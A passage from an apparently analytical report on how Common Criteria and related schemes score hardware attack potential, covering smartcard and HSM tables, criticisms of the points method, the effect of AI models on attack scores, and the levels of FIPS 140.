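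Under the general table, the same attack scores 7 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment. If the attacker can easily get cards and runs no risk of detection, access adds nothing and the total is 20. A product with a 20-point weakness meets AVA_VAN.4 and fails AVA_VAN.5, the same verdict as under the smartcard table. Scores from the two tables are not interchangeable, however, because a score of 25 fails AVA_VAN.5 in the smartcard table and passes it in the general one.

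No formula can convert scores between the two tables, because they weight the factors differently. In the general table, time can contribute 19 of the 25 points needed for AVA_VAN.5. In the smartcard table, it can contribute at most 16 of 31, and only if each repetition of the attack is also slow.

The previous section described an attack that takes a lone expert more than six months. Under the general table, a product open to that attack can still earn AVA_VAN.5. Under the smartcard table, identifying the attack scores 6 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. If a proficient person can then repeat it within a day on an ordinary computer, exploitation adds 7. The total is 19, so the chip fails every grade above AVA_VAN.2.

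Even if an expert needed more than four months to attack each further card, exploitation would add only 16 points, for a total of 28. A chip with that weakness would fail AVA_VAN.5 unless the attack took too long to be useful. The same grade therefore gives more assurance against a patient lone attacker when it is based on the smartcard table.

### Secrets shared by every device

Now suppose the key in the example is a master key that the developer stored in every card. Whoever has it can attack all the other cards without opening them. ENISA states as a general rule that exploitation then earns no points, because the script can include the key. Without the 10 points for exploitation, the attack scores 15. The product gets no rating and fails every grade, including AVA_VAN.1.

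The chip is no easier to open than before, and the expert still needs six weeks, a restricted manual and a €50,000 measuring station. But the attacker now has to do this work only once for all ten million cards. If each card had its own key, the attacker would have to repeat the exploitation phase for every card. Where the developer keeps secrets can therefore affect the score more than better physical protection of the chip.

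According to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), smartcards often contain symmetric keys shared across a whole class of devices. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association that writes specifications for secure chips. Many connected devices instead have individual identities and use public-key cryptography, so an attacker who recovers one key compromises only one device, unless they find an easy way to recover keys from the others.

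GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) gives two examples that differ only in the type of secret. In both, the attacker disturbs a chip's power supply, clock or electromagnetic surroundings as it starts up, so that the chip skips checking its software's signature. Finding the right settings takes an expert up to a month with specialised equipment, which scores 11 points.

In one version, the attack reveals a secret common to all devices of that type, and a layman can then load malicious software onto any of them within an hour. Exploitation adds 2 points for the equipment that communicates with the device, bringing the total to 13. ENISA's rule would give 0 for a compromised master key, but here the attacker still has to load software onto every target. In the other version, the devices share no secret, so a proficient attacker has to repeat the disturbance on each one. That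 takes up to a day and specialised equipment, which adds 9 points and brings the total to 20.

A certified product can still have such weaknesses despite the master-key rule. Identification alone can reach 31 points if it requires more than four months (6), multiple experts (7), critical+ knowledge (9), several types of bespoke equipment (7) and at least 30 samples (2). A product could therefore pass AVA_VAN.5 even though one project on that scale would expose the secret in every copy.

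### How evaluators choose the levels

Evaluators often have to estimate elapsed time. ENISA expects AVA_VAN.5 testing to take about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. Laboratories therefore seldom carry out the longest attacks in full. They may use the "over four months" row only when their measurements support the estimate, and a lucky success or an intuition is not enough. If the developer disputes a well-founded estimate, the laboratory has to do extra tests. If they still disagree, the certification body decides.

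An expert differs from a proficient attacker mainly in the ability to innovate. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a user manual describes, while an expert can invent a technique or adapt a complex one to a new target. Skill with difficult machinery can also make someone an expert, even if the attack is well known. Evaluators have to score the attack as an outsider would experience it, ignoring the advantage of scripts their laboratory developed for earlier products.

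Equipment is easier to classify, because purchase price is the main criterion:

| Purchase price, new or refurbished | Level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Low-end oscilloscope, high-end graphics card, station for voltage glitches |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | High-end laser station, high-end oscilloscope, low-end focused ion beam |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end focused ion beam, chip reverse engineering station |

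A focused ion beam can cut and add wires inside a chip. The price used in scoring is the purchase price, which can overstate what an attack costs someone who rents the machine or has access to a university laboratory. ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider the "bespoke" level when an attacker can rent the equipment. Falling prices also reduce scores. If the price of a machine needed in both phases drops from €210,000 to €190,000, the attack loses 4 points, which can lower a score from 33, a pass at AVA_VAN.5, to 29, a fail.

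The number of samples replaces the general table's window of opportunity factor. ENISA assumes that attackers can obtain cards and study them for as long as they like, so the risk that an owner will notice adds no points. Attackers may need several samples because some attacks destroy cards, succeed only occasionally or combine measurements from several cards. A chip package that is part of the target of evaluation and very hard to remove safely can add 2 points to identification and 4 to exploitation.

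For inside knowledge, the smartcard table adds a level called "critical+" for information that only a few individuals have. Reading it may require tools that exist only at the developer's premises. Extracting useful information would take so much effort that the developer would probably notice, even if an insider helped. Critical+ information scores 9 points. Critical information, which teams within the developer's organisation may see under strict need-to-know rules, scores 6. Evaluators count knowledge needed for identification only once, because the attack script includes it for the exploitation phase.

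### When an attack is "not practical"

An attack is "not practical" if no attacker could make worthwhile use of it. If any one factor is rated "not practical", the whole attack is rated "high" whatever the other factors add up to, so it cannot prevent an AVA_VAN.5 certificate.

How long an attack can take and still be practical depends on how the card's issuer runs its system. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys and works with an online system. If the issuer blocks lost cards within days of a report, a week-long attack is not practical. But if the card holds keys for the whole system, blocking it does not help, and even a year-long attack may be worthwhile. ENISA prefers a separate decision for each attack scenario, but where evaluators need a general limit, it suggests three to five years, which is about how long a generation of cards stays in use.

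For samples, the limit depends on *n*, the number of products the developer expects to make. An attack is not practical from the following number of samples upwards, with logarithms to base 10 and the results of the formulas rounded down:

- identification: the smaller of 2,000 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²)
- exploitation: the smaller of 500 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³)

With 20,000 products, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. For a card made in the millions, they are 2,000 and 500. An attack that used up 600 such cards per success would therefore not count against the product, even if the attacker could afford them.

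ENISA also applies "not practical" to knowledge when the information exists only on highly secured computer systems at protected sites. Critical+ information is "not practical" in the exploitation phase because someone repeating an attack could not be expected to obtain it again.

### Open samples and known secrets

Evaluators sometimes work with chips that ordinary customers cannot buy. On an "open sample", they can run their own test software or switch off some protections. A "sample with known secrets" contains a key that they know or can choose, so they can quickly check whether an attack is recovering the right value. Some side-channel attacks require a sample with known secrets, because the attacker must first learn how the chip's power use varies with the key.

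Open samples can save the laboratory months. An evaluator looking for a weak spot with a laser can use one to find promising spots before attacking the real product. Otherwise, the evaluator may have to try a huge number of positions, energies and timings on chips that disable themselves when they detect an attack.

Evaluators calculate the score twice to avoid making the product look weaker than it is. The first score is an estimate of the effort an attacker would need without special samples. The second is based on the effort the evaluators needed with the samples, plus points for the difficulty of obtaining them. The lower score normally counts.

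Suppose an expert without special samples would need two months, a restricted manual, specialised equipment and 50 cards. Identification then scores 5 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 17. With an open sample, the evaluator needs three weeks and fewer than ten cards, which scores 3 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 13 before adding the points for the open sample. In either case, repeating the attack takes an expert three weeks with specialised equipment, which adds 14 points.

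The same chip can pass or fail AVA_VAN.5 depending on how closely the developer controls its open samples. If the developer gives them to any partner that signs a non-disclosure agreement, they are rated "restricted" and add 2 points. The second calculation then gives 15 for identification, and the chip fails with a total of 29. If the developer controls the samples closely enough for a "sensitive" rating, they add 5 points. The second calculation then gives 18, so the lower figure of 17 from the first calculation counts, and the chip passes with a total of 31.

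The rule that the lower result counts has an exception. The whole attack counts as not practical if it would not be practical without special samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the relevant function on products in the field. ENISA requires a reassessment if the developer later changes that statement.

Developers also have to consider "sibling products", products on the market that resemble the evaluated one but have fewer protections or more functions. An attacker might practise on a sibling instead of an open sample. If anyone can buy the sibling but no outsider knows it would serve as a substitute, it scores 2 points, the same as a restricted sample.

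### Hardware devices with security boxes

HSMs and payment terminals are larger than smartcards, and much of their protection is in the casing around the chips. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers attacks such as loosening a seal with a hairdryer, cutting through resin and bridging the wires of a mesh that detects drilling. An attacker might also fire a shaped explosive charge to disable the circuit that erases the keys before it can react. An attack is complete only when the attacker reaches something the product must protect, so opening the casing is not enough.

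The security-box table also adds identification and exploitation. Its points for equipment are the same as in the smartcard table, but the other factors differ:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to one day | 1 | 2 |
| | Up to one week | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to one month | 3 | 4 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
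| | Proficient | 1 | 1 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 |
| | Multiple experts | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 |
| Samples | Non-functional | 1 | 1 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate | 2 | 3 |
| | Difficult | 4 | 5 |

Time here means working time, with 40 hours in a week and 180 in a month. If a computer or measuring device runs unattended, evaluators divide its hours by three, so ten days of continuous measurement count as 80 hours.

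The score depends on the condition of the samples as well as their number. A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware and is useful mainly for studying the casing. A functional sample has the firmware but no valid keys, so a payment terminal in this condition cannot process real payments. A fully operational sample works in the real system. Evaluators multiply the points for one sample by 1.5 for two samples, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more than ten. One fully operational sample earns 4 points in one phase, so more than ten earn 20. To limit inflated scores, laboratories have to justify the number of samples and use a lower-scoring combination if one would work.

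This table still includes the window of opportunity, which makes sense for devices that stand in shops and server rooms. "Easy" means less than an hour of access, "moderate" less than a day and "difficult" at least a week, so no definition covers access of between a day and a week.

| Score of a successful attack | The product resists attackers with attack potential up to | Grades the product can still meet |
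|---|---|---|
| 0–13.5 | No rating | None |
| 14–15.5 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 16–24.5 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–34.5 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 |
| 35 or more | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose the six-week attack from the smartcard example works on an HSM. The expert practises on one functional sample. Identification scores 5 for time, 2 for expertise, 2 for knowledge, 2 for the sample and 3 for equipment, a total of 14. A proficient thief then steals an HSM in use and repeats the attack elsewhere in four days, without risk of detection. Exploitation scores 3 for time, 1 for expertise, 4 for the fully operational device and 4 for equipment, a total of 12. The two phases add up to 26, so the HSM can meet AVA_VAN.4 but is nine points short of AVA_VAN.5.

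If the thief had to work in the server room for those four days, the window of opportunity would fall between "moderate" and "difficult", adding 3 to 5 points for a total of 29 to 31. The HSM would still fail AVA_VAN.5, although a smartcard would pass with a score of 31.

ENISA explains the two phases in largely the same way for security boxes as for smartcards, but leaves out the master-key rule for security boxes. Evaluators could still reach a similar result by scoring each factor, since someone who already has a shared key needs little time, skill or equipment to use it against another device.

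### Schemes that borrowed the method

PSA Certified, a scheme for chips in connected devices, uses the smartcard points without the factor for open samples. Products at its Levels 2, 3 and 4 must resist attacks that score up to 15, 20 and 24, all below the 31 points for AVA_VAN.5. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, uses the four band names from basic to high. According to the standard, evaluations with a fixed time budget are unlikely to cover moderate and high attack potential, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match such attackers. For road vehicles, the example scale in ISO/SAE 21434 has a single sum, like the general table. It rates an attack of 25 points or more as having "very low" feasibility, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) shows. The scale has no step between one month and six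 months, so a two-month attack earns 17 points for time, compared with 7 in Common Criteria. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes another vehicle scale, which gives two months 10 points.

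## Whether the score measures an attacker

Official documents often describe the AVA_VAN grades in terms of people. For example, the draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* covers smartcard platforms that resist "attackers with significant resources and skills" at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Reading a grade this way assumes that points for different kinds of effort can be meaningfully added, that the developer's interests don't distort the total, that the same method works for every type of attack, and that a score stays correct after certification. Critics have questioned all four assumptions.

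### Adding different kinds of effort

The levels of each factor are ranked, so an expert has more skill than a proficient person, but nobody has measured how much more. Adding the points also assumes that a point in one factor is equivalent to a point in another. In the general table, the step from layman to proficient adds 3 points, as does the step from two months to three or from a public manual to one that requires a non-disclosure agreement. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven".

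The total does not track what an attack costs, because labour cost is a rate of pay multiplied by time, while the rating adds separate points for expertise and time. An expert costs about six times as much for six months as for one, yet expertise adds 6 points in either case. Adding points could represent multiplication if the points were logarithms, but then every doubling of the time would add the same number of points. In the general table, however, going from one week to two adds 1 point, from two weeks to a month adds 2, from one month to two adds 3, and from two months to four adds 6. Beyond six months, extra time adds nothing.

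Very different attackers can therefore get the same score:

| Factor | Patient amateur | Well-connected team |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over six months: 19 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

Changing the key every month stops the amateur but not the team. Only the evaluators' report distinguishes these two attackers, and buyers rarely see it. Schemes publish the security target and the certification report but not the evaluators' report, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's account of how evaluations go wrong. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites Schröder and Breier's study of machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that no single value can express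 an attacker's effort.

Multiplying the factors creates a different problem. The car standard ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is, and one of them uses a product taken from CVSS, a common system for rating the severity of software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the type of access the attacker needs, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges required and U for any action the victim must take. A higher E means an easier attack. For physical access V is 0.20, and the other three values multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. The standard rates everything up to 1.05 as "very low" feasibility. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out, this method gives the same rating to an open debug port that exposes the key of a whole fleet and to a key inside an evaluated secure chip. The additive method can rate the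 two differently.

The same paper proposes comparing attacks without arithmetic. One attack "dominates" another if it can do all the same damage and does not require a higher level of any factor. Reading a key through an open debug port dominates recovering it from power measurements, so the port needs attention first. In seven of ten published attacks on car components, the attackers used an easy route of this kind, through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. But dominance leaves many pairs of attacks undecided. It cannot rank the amateur against the team, because the amateur needs more time and the team needs more of nearly everything else. A certification body has to reach a yes or no for every attack, and adding up the factor scores always allows it to do so.

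The best defence of the points is that experts have tuned them on known attacks. Merle, in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a presentation given before Common Criteria adopted version 3, describes how chip vendors, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies revised the smartcard table after years of use. They scored standard attacks to check the table and to provide examples for later ratings. If specialists agree that one known attack is harder than another, they can adjust the points until the totals match that ranking. A table tuned this way should sort attacks similar to the examples sensibly, but it is much less useful for rating an attack unlike any of them.

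The tuning also changes over time. Merle's table already required 31 points for the highest grade, but its top level for time was "over one month", worth 5 points for identification and 8 for exploitation. The present table adds a level for over four months, worth 6 and 10. An attack that takes over four months in each phase now earns 3 more points than before, against the same pass mark. An attack that uses up twenty cards in each phase earns 3 fewer.

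### Whether evaluators agree

A convention is useful only if different laboratories apply it consistently. No published trial seems to have had several laboratories independently score the same attack, so the evidence of consistency is indirect.

Practitioners regard consistency as a problem. *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (Boswell, 2012) lists consistency between national schemes, laboratories and individual evaluations among the general challenges for Common Criteria. Its list of challenges for technical attacks starts with the word "repeatability", repeated three times. In the experience of Boswell, then technical manager of the laboratory SiVenture, adding technical detail to the rules and discussing cases together helps laboratories arrive at similar ratings.

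*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study, examined how evaluators in different laboratories and countries try to reach the same result. It found that schemes sometimes avoid reviewing source code to make results more reliable and to spare laboratories slow, expensive work. Evaluations without this review are less thorough. AVA_VAN grades 3 and above require evaluators to examine the implementation, which leaves more room for them to differ.

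Skill also affects how accurately people score. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) analysed how people with different backgrounds rated software vulnerabilities in CVSS. Knowledge of attack techniques reduced errors by almost 60% on two metrics, one of them attack complexity. CVSS is a different scale, but attack complexity is its closest metric to attack potential.

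In *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment according to ISO/SAE 21434*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) describe limits to realistic and consistent ratings that they encountered while working for a car parts supplier. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, they found that analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently, a factor that can change a total score by 10 points.

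*Automotive Hardware Attacks* shows how much the score depends on such choices. It rates an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's control unit skip a check on its software. The attack scores 27 points for someone who has to develop it. For someone repeating the published procedure, it scores 11 with their own copy of the unit, 15 with the access of a repair workshop, and 21 if they have to remove the unit from someone else's car unnoticed. These scores cover all four feasibility ratings in the standard, from very low to high, although the control unit is the same each time. A Common Criteria evaluation involves fewer such choices, because the security target states where the product will operate and who can reach it.

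### Who decides the score

The laboratory proposes the score, and the developer usually pays the laboratory. Patel notes that Common Criteria can prescribe functional tests step by step but can describe vulnerability analysis only as a process, because nobody can write instructions for finding an unknown flaw. The depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and Patel expects commercial pressure to influence it when the developer also picks the laboratory. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* warns that developers may look for evaluators who make the process easy at the expense of quality.

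Neither work measures how often this happens. Patel makes no claims about frequency and describes vulnerability analysis as the subject furthest from the hands-on experience Patel gained at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Outsiders would find the frequency hard to check. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier object that Common Criteria prescribes no system for monitoring how certification works in practice.

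The developer can also influence the score. In European smartcard evaluations, evaluators have to justify their value for each factor, and ENISA gives the developer a chance to challenge the calculation before certification. This is reasonable because the developer knows best who has seen a given document, but the developer has a reason to challenge only the scores that are too low. A small change can be enough for the chip to pass. If an attack scores 29 and the developer shows that a manual the evaluators rated as "restricted" is in fact "sensitive", the identification phase gains 2 points and the chip passes AVA_VAN.5.

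The certification body makes the final decision, which is the main protection against generous scores. ENISA's rules also make it harder for a developer to pressure a laboratory into conceding. If a dispute leads to extra tests, the laboratory must tell the certification body and count those tests separately from the planned work, so that they don't displace other attacks.

Laboratories must also show that they are competent. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) sets out the skills and equipment laboratories need for each type of attack in the smartcard rules. In *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025) describe how a Polish state laboratory prepared for EUCC. They explain that a national authority must confirm that a laboratory has these abilities before it may work at the "high" level. Accreditation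 is enough at the "substantial" level.

Shared catalogues of attacks further limit a laboratory's discretion, since it cannot quietly leave out an attack that everyone in the field expects it to try. But developers help to write these rules. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) describes the rating procedure as the joint work of vendors, certification bodies and laboratories. Boswell argues that such groups need everyone with a stake in the result, including competitors and the organisations that bear the risk. Competitors have little reason to accept a lenient rule that benefits only a rival, though they would all benefit from a table that is lenient to everyone. These safeguards work best for known attacks on chips, where a certification body can compare a score with many earlier ones, and do less to ensure that a laboratory looks hard for new attacks.

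### Remote attacks and chains of flaws

The most detailed catalogues are about chips, but laboratories now apply the smartcard method to many other products. O'Donoghue, presenting the work of GlobalPlatform's attack experts in May 2026, said that the industry uses the method for purposes nobody intended because it has few other accepted ones. Smartcards run simple software, so the method concentrates on physical attacks. Phones and other connected devices run complex software and receive regular updates, and their owners worry more about attacks over a network.

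Several factors matter little for a remote attack. The number of samples matters mainly when attempts destroy chips, and a remote attacker does not need to remove the chip from its package. Suppose experts in several fields spend more than four months on a remote attack, using public information and ordinary computers. In the smartcard table, identification scores 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 1 for equipment. If a layman can run the finished program within an hour, exploitation adds 2, for a total of 16. A product with this weakness can meet AVA_VAN.2 at most. Even if the experts needed critical+ information, which adds 9 points, the total would be only 25.

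The smartcard table is therefore strict about software. Almost any practical remote attack the evaluators find will make a product fail AVA_VAN.5. Finding one in a large body of code within a few person-months is difficult, so for software the certificate depends even more on how well the evaluators search.

O'Donoghue also complains that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts. The example is a published attack on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a phone's processor. The attacker starts from an already compromised ordinary program on the phone and combines four flaws to take control of the protected area. Each flaw on its own scores 6 to 8 points for identification, based on one expert working for between a week and a month with standard equipment and one sample.

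Adding the four scores gives 24 to 32 points. Under ENISA's rules, however, evaluators should rate the whole attack path once. If the expert finds all four flaws within four months, the path scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 11 in total. Suppose again that repeating the attack adds 2 points. The total is then 13, which is too low for any grade. Adding the four scores would instead give 26 to 34 with the same 2 points included, which might justify AVA_VAN.5.

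Rating the path once is the sounder choice, because the same expert does all the work and should be counted only once. But it gives a developer little credit for a design that forces attackers to find four flaws instead of one. According to O'Donoghue, successful remote attacks on these environments are rare, and almost every known example combines several flaws. Most flaws are useless to an attacker or only cause a crash, so an attacker may have to discard many before finding some that can be combined. In ENISA's table, that difficulty affects only the elapsed time.

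Common Criteria partly answers the complaint by telling evaluators to consider weaknesses in combination. It leaves open O'Donoghue's question of whether the starting conditions of an attack, such as the compromised program, should affect its rating. The GlobalPlatform group is working on a catalogue that includes software attacks, a way to rate them, and a procedure for flaws that evaluators cannot prove exploitable. The draft levels depend mainly on the attacker's time and expertise. A product that resists "low" attacks withstands basic code analysis and public tools, while the top level covers attackers who study the product in depth and write their own tools.

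Bergé and Furgel (2015) tried to fill this gap in *D33.1 Addendum to CEM*, which proposed a separate points table for separation kernels, small operating system cores that isolate programs from one another. The proposal included a method for combining partial attacks. A decade later, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec still found no recognised source of attack methods for evaluating software at AVA_VAN.5. Their laboratory, which was testing a program that authorises electronic signatures, borrowed a table from CSPN, a scheme for software products.

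The laboratory used the table to show that one of its own penetration tests was demanding enough for the grade. The test scored 29 points, above the 25 required for "very high". Critical knowledge accounted for 11 of the 29, because the testers had reviewed the source code. Without those 11 points the total would be 18, so the result depends on whether a real attacker would also need the code. The test also received 8 points for expertise, because it required writing complex software, and 2 for specialised software, in an entry that refers back to the one for expertise. The same work may therefore have been counted twice. A high score helped the laboratory demonstrate its competence, and there was no catalogue to check the score against.

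Other technologies fit the factors even less well. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) applied the method to quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of light to share keys. The study left out elapsed time, the factor that carries the most points in the general table, because its authors could not meaningfully define how long an attacker would have access to such a system or how often its maker would revise it.

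### Scores that fall after certification

An attack becomes easier once someone has published it. In the car example, publication lowers the score from 27 to 11, because repeating the attack takes a week, while discovering it took months. Tools also get cheaper. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reports that equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage now starts at tens of dollars, and equipment for electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred. ENISA would rate equipment at these prices as standard.

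The smartcard rule on mature attacks allows for part of this, because later products must resist such attacks on stricter terms. Boswell lists techniques that changed what evaluators expected of chips, including power analysis, attacks with light, and lasers aimed at the back of the chip. Laboratories adopt a technique once they can repeat it reliably, so skilled attackers may use it earlier.

Products already in use don't benefit from stricter rules. *Managing the risk for chip-based documents*, a paper from the smartcard industry association Eurosmart, calls this "security erosion". A passport is typically valid for ten years, but an EUCC certificate lasts at most five. While a passport is in use, attackers gain experience and better equipment, but its chip stays the same.

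Reassessment can detect the erosion but can't repair the chip. Under the draft EUCC rules that Eurosmart examined, a certification body that confirmed a new exploitable flaw would archive the old certificate and issue another with a lower AVA_VAN grade or a narrower scope. The new certificate gives buyers accurate information, but it can also create a legal problem, because EU rules often require AVA_VAN.5 for identity documents and a government cannot replace millions of passports quickly.

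Eurosmart recommends that authorities stop buying an affected product but keep using the copies already issued, after analysing the risk and adding other protections. It cites the EU regulation on tachographs, which keeps flawed products off the market but lets authorities decide case by case what to do about those in use. That regulation also requires manufacturers to test for vulnerabilities at least every two years. Eurosmart's members sell these chips and would suffer from mass recalls, but such recalls would also be difficult to carry out. A buyer's product may therefore remain in lawful use after it has stopped meeting the grade on its original certificate.

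*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* notes that vendors may hesitate to make a certified product more secure because any change invalidates the certification.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* suggests allowing for ageing from the start by rating an attack as if the attacker were repeating a known procedure, unless evidence shows that every copy of the product requires new work. The paper's reason is that cars stay on the road for well over a decade, which gives instructions and extracted keys time to spread. The exploitation score for smartcards measures nearly the same thing, the effort of repeating a known attack, but the pass mark applies only to the sum of the identification and exploitation scores.

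### AI and the five factors

AI can make an attack easier without anyone publishing it. The power measurement attack on an HSM described earlier scored 24 in the general table. Suppose an AI model enables a proficient person to do the expert's work, and to do it in two weeks instead of two months:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
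| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 24 | 16 |

The attack drops from the high band to the moderate one. Without AI, an HSM with this weakness would already have failed AVA_VAN.5 but could have met AVA_VAN.4. Now it can meet only AVA_VAN.3. The three-month version of the attack matters more, because it scores 27 points and an HSM vulnerable to it can still be certified at AVA_VAN.5. If AI shortens that attack in the same proportion, to about three weeks, the score becomes 18, and an unmodified HSM certified at AVA_VAN.5 would then meet only AVA_VAN.3.

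If the model could also work out the contents of the restricted manual by analysing the device, the two-week attack would lose another 3 points and score 13. The device would then meet only AVA_VAN.2. O'Donoghue similarly asks whether a rating for software should count the time for reverse engineering and drop the points for inside knowledge.

Physical work limits how far AI can lower the score, because an attacker still has to obtain the device and measure it. In the smartcard table, the six-week attack described earlier scored 15 for identification and 10 for exploitation. If a proficient person with AI could develop it in two weeks, identification would fall to 10. Exploitation would stay at 10 if measurements take up most of the four days. The total would drop from 25 to 20, which is still enough to lower the card from AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.2.

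Evidence from 2026 suggests that changes of this size are realistic, at least for work done entirely on computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. In the general table, 60 hours earns 1 point.

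The attack on HAWK tests the ratings only indirectly, because it was mathematical and Common Criteria does not assess the mathematical quality of algorithms. The attack required no samples or laboratory equipment, though the researcher's own expertise would still count toward a rating. But it shows that a long period without a successful attack by human experts is weak evidence that the next attack will take a long time.

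*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on the same model's ability to attack software. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Both skills count towards identification. A jump in the ability to exploit flaws would matter even on its own for attacks like O'Donoghue's example, where much of the difficulty is in turning separate flaws into a working attack.

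It is unclear how evaluators should score the model itself. If it counts as a source of skill, expertise falls from expert to proficient, as in the table above. But it might also count as equipment. Mythos Preview would then fit the definition of bespoke equipment, because Anthropic controls its distribution and gave it only to selected organisations. This would raise the HSM attack from 16 points to 19, still in the moderate band. The extra points would disappear once anyone could use a model of similar ability, so an AI company's release decision could lower the scores of attacks on chips and HSMs worldwide.

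Evaluators can use the same models. A laboratory that searches more code in the same three person-months will find more of the easy attacks before certification, so new certificates may become more reliable. Older certificates would not, unless someone pays for a reassessment. The rules do not yet account for either effect. O'Donoghue's presentation lists "agentic AI" as a new topic under the time needed to find a vulnerability, but does not propose how to score it.

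## The four security levels of FIPS 140

Each of the four security levels of FIPS 140 requires a cryptographic module to have a certain set of protections. Testers never score an attack, so there are no disputes over points.

### Eleven areas and one overall level

A module receives a level in each of the standard's eleven areas, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A module with Level 4 physical security and Level 2 authentication, for example, has an overall level of 2.

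Developers publish the levels in a document called the security policy, which also contains the rules for operating the module. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* gives these levels for an HSM:

| Area | What the requirements cover | Level of the QASM |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic module specification | The boundary, the components inside it and the approved algorithms | 3 |
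| Cryptographic module interfaces | The paths by which data, commands and keys enter and leave | 3 |
| Roles, services and authentication | What each operator may do, and how operators prove who they are | 3 |
| Software/firmware security | Checks that nobody has altered the module's code | 3 |
| Operational environment | The operating system on which the module runs | Not applicable |
| Physical security | Casings, seals, coatings and sensors | 3 |
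| Non-invasive security | Protection against side-channel attacks | Not applicable |
| Sensitive security parameter management | Creation, entry, storage and zeroization of keys and similar values | 3 |
| Self-tests | Tests that the module runs on itself | 3 |
| Life-cycle assurance | Design, development, delivery and user guidance | 3 |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Protection against attacks that the other areas leave out | Not applicable |
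| **Overall** | | **3** |

An area marked "not applicable" does not lower the overall level. The QASM's Level 3 is based on eight areas, and a buyer who sees only the overall level cannot tell that none of them covers side-channel attacks. Ratings in some of the eight are also weak evidence of strength. The module specification area, for instance, has the same requirements at every level, so a 3 there means only that the module met them.

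The cryptographic boundary of the QASM is its aluminium housing. Crypto4A sells the module inside larger appliances, which also contain one to four ordinary computers that have Intel processors and run a hardened version of Linux. These computers are outside the boundary, although they connect directly to the QASM and applications send it requests through them.

The validation also applies only to one hardware version running one firmware version. Operators have to run a command to confirm both versions and check that the module's mode is "FIPS". If the mode is "STANDARD", Crypto4A considers the module non-validated, even though the hardware is the same.

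### The requirements at each level

The testing company atsec (2019) summarised the ISO/IEC 19790:2012 requirements behind FIPS 140-3 by area and level. These are the ones that matter most to an attacker:

| Protection | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Production-grade parts | Opaque covering and evidence of tampering | Strong casing or coating, tamper response at covers and doors, protection from probing | Tamper-responding envelope, protection against fault injection |
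| Abnormal voltage and temperature | No requirement | No requirement | Protective features or testing | Protective features |
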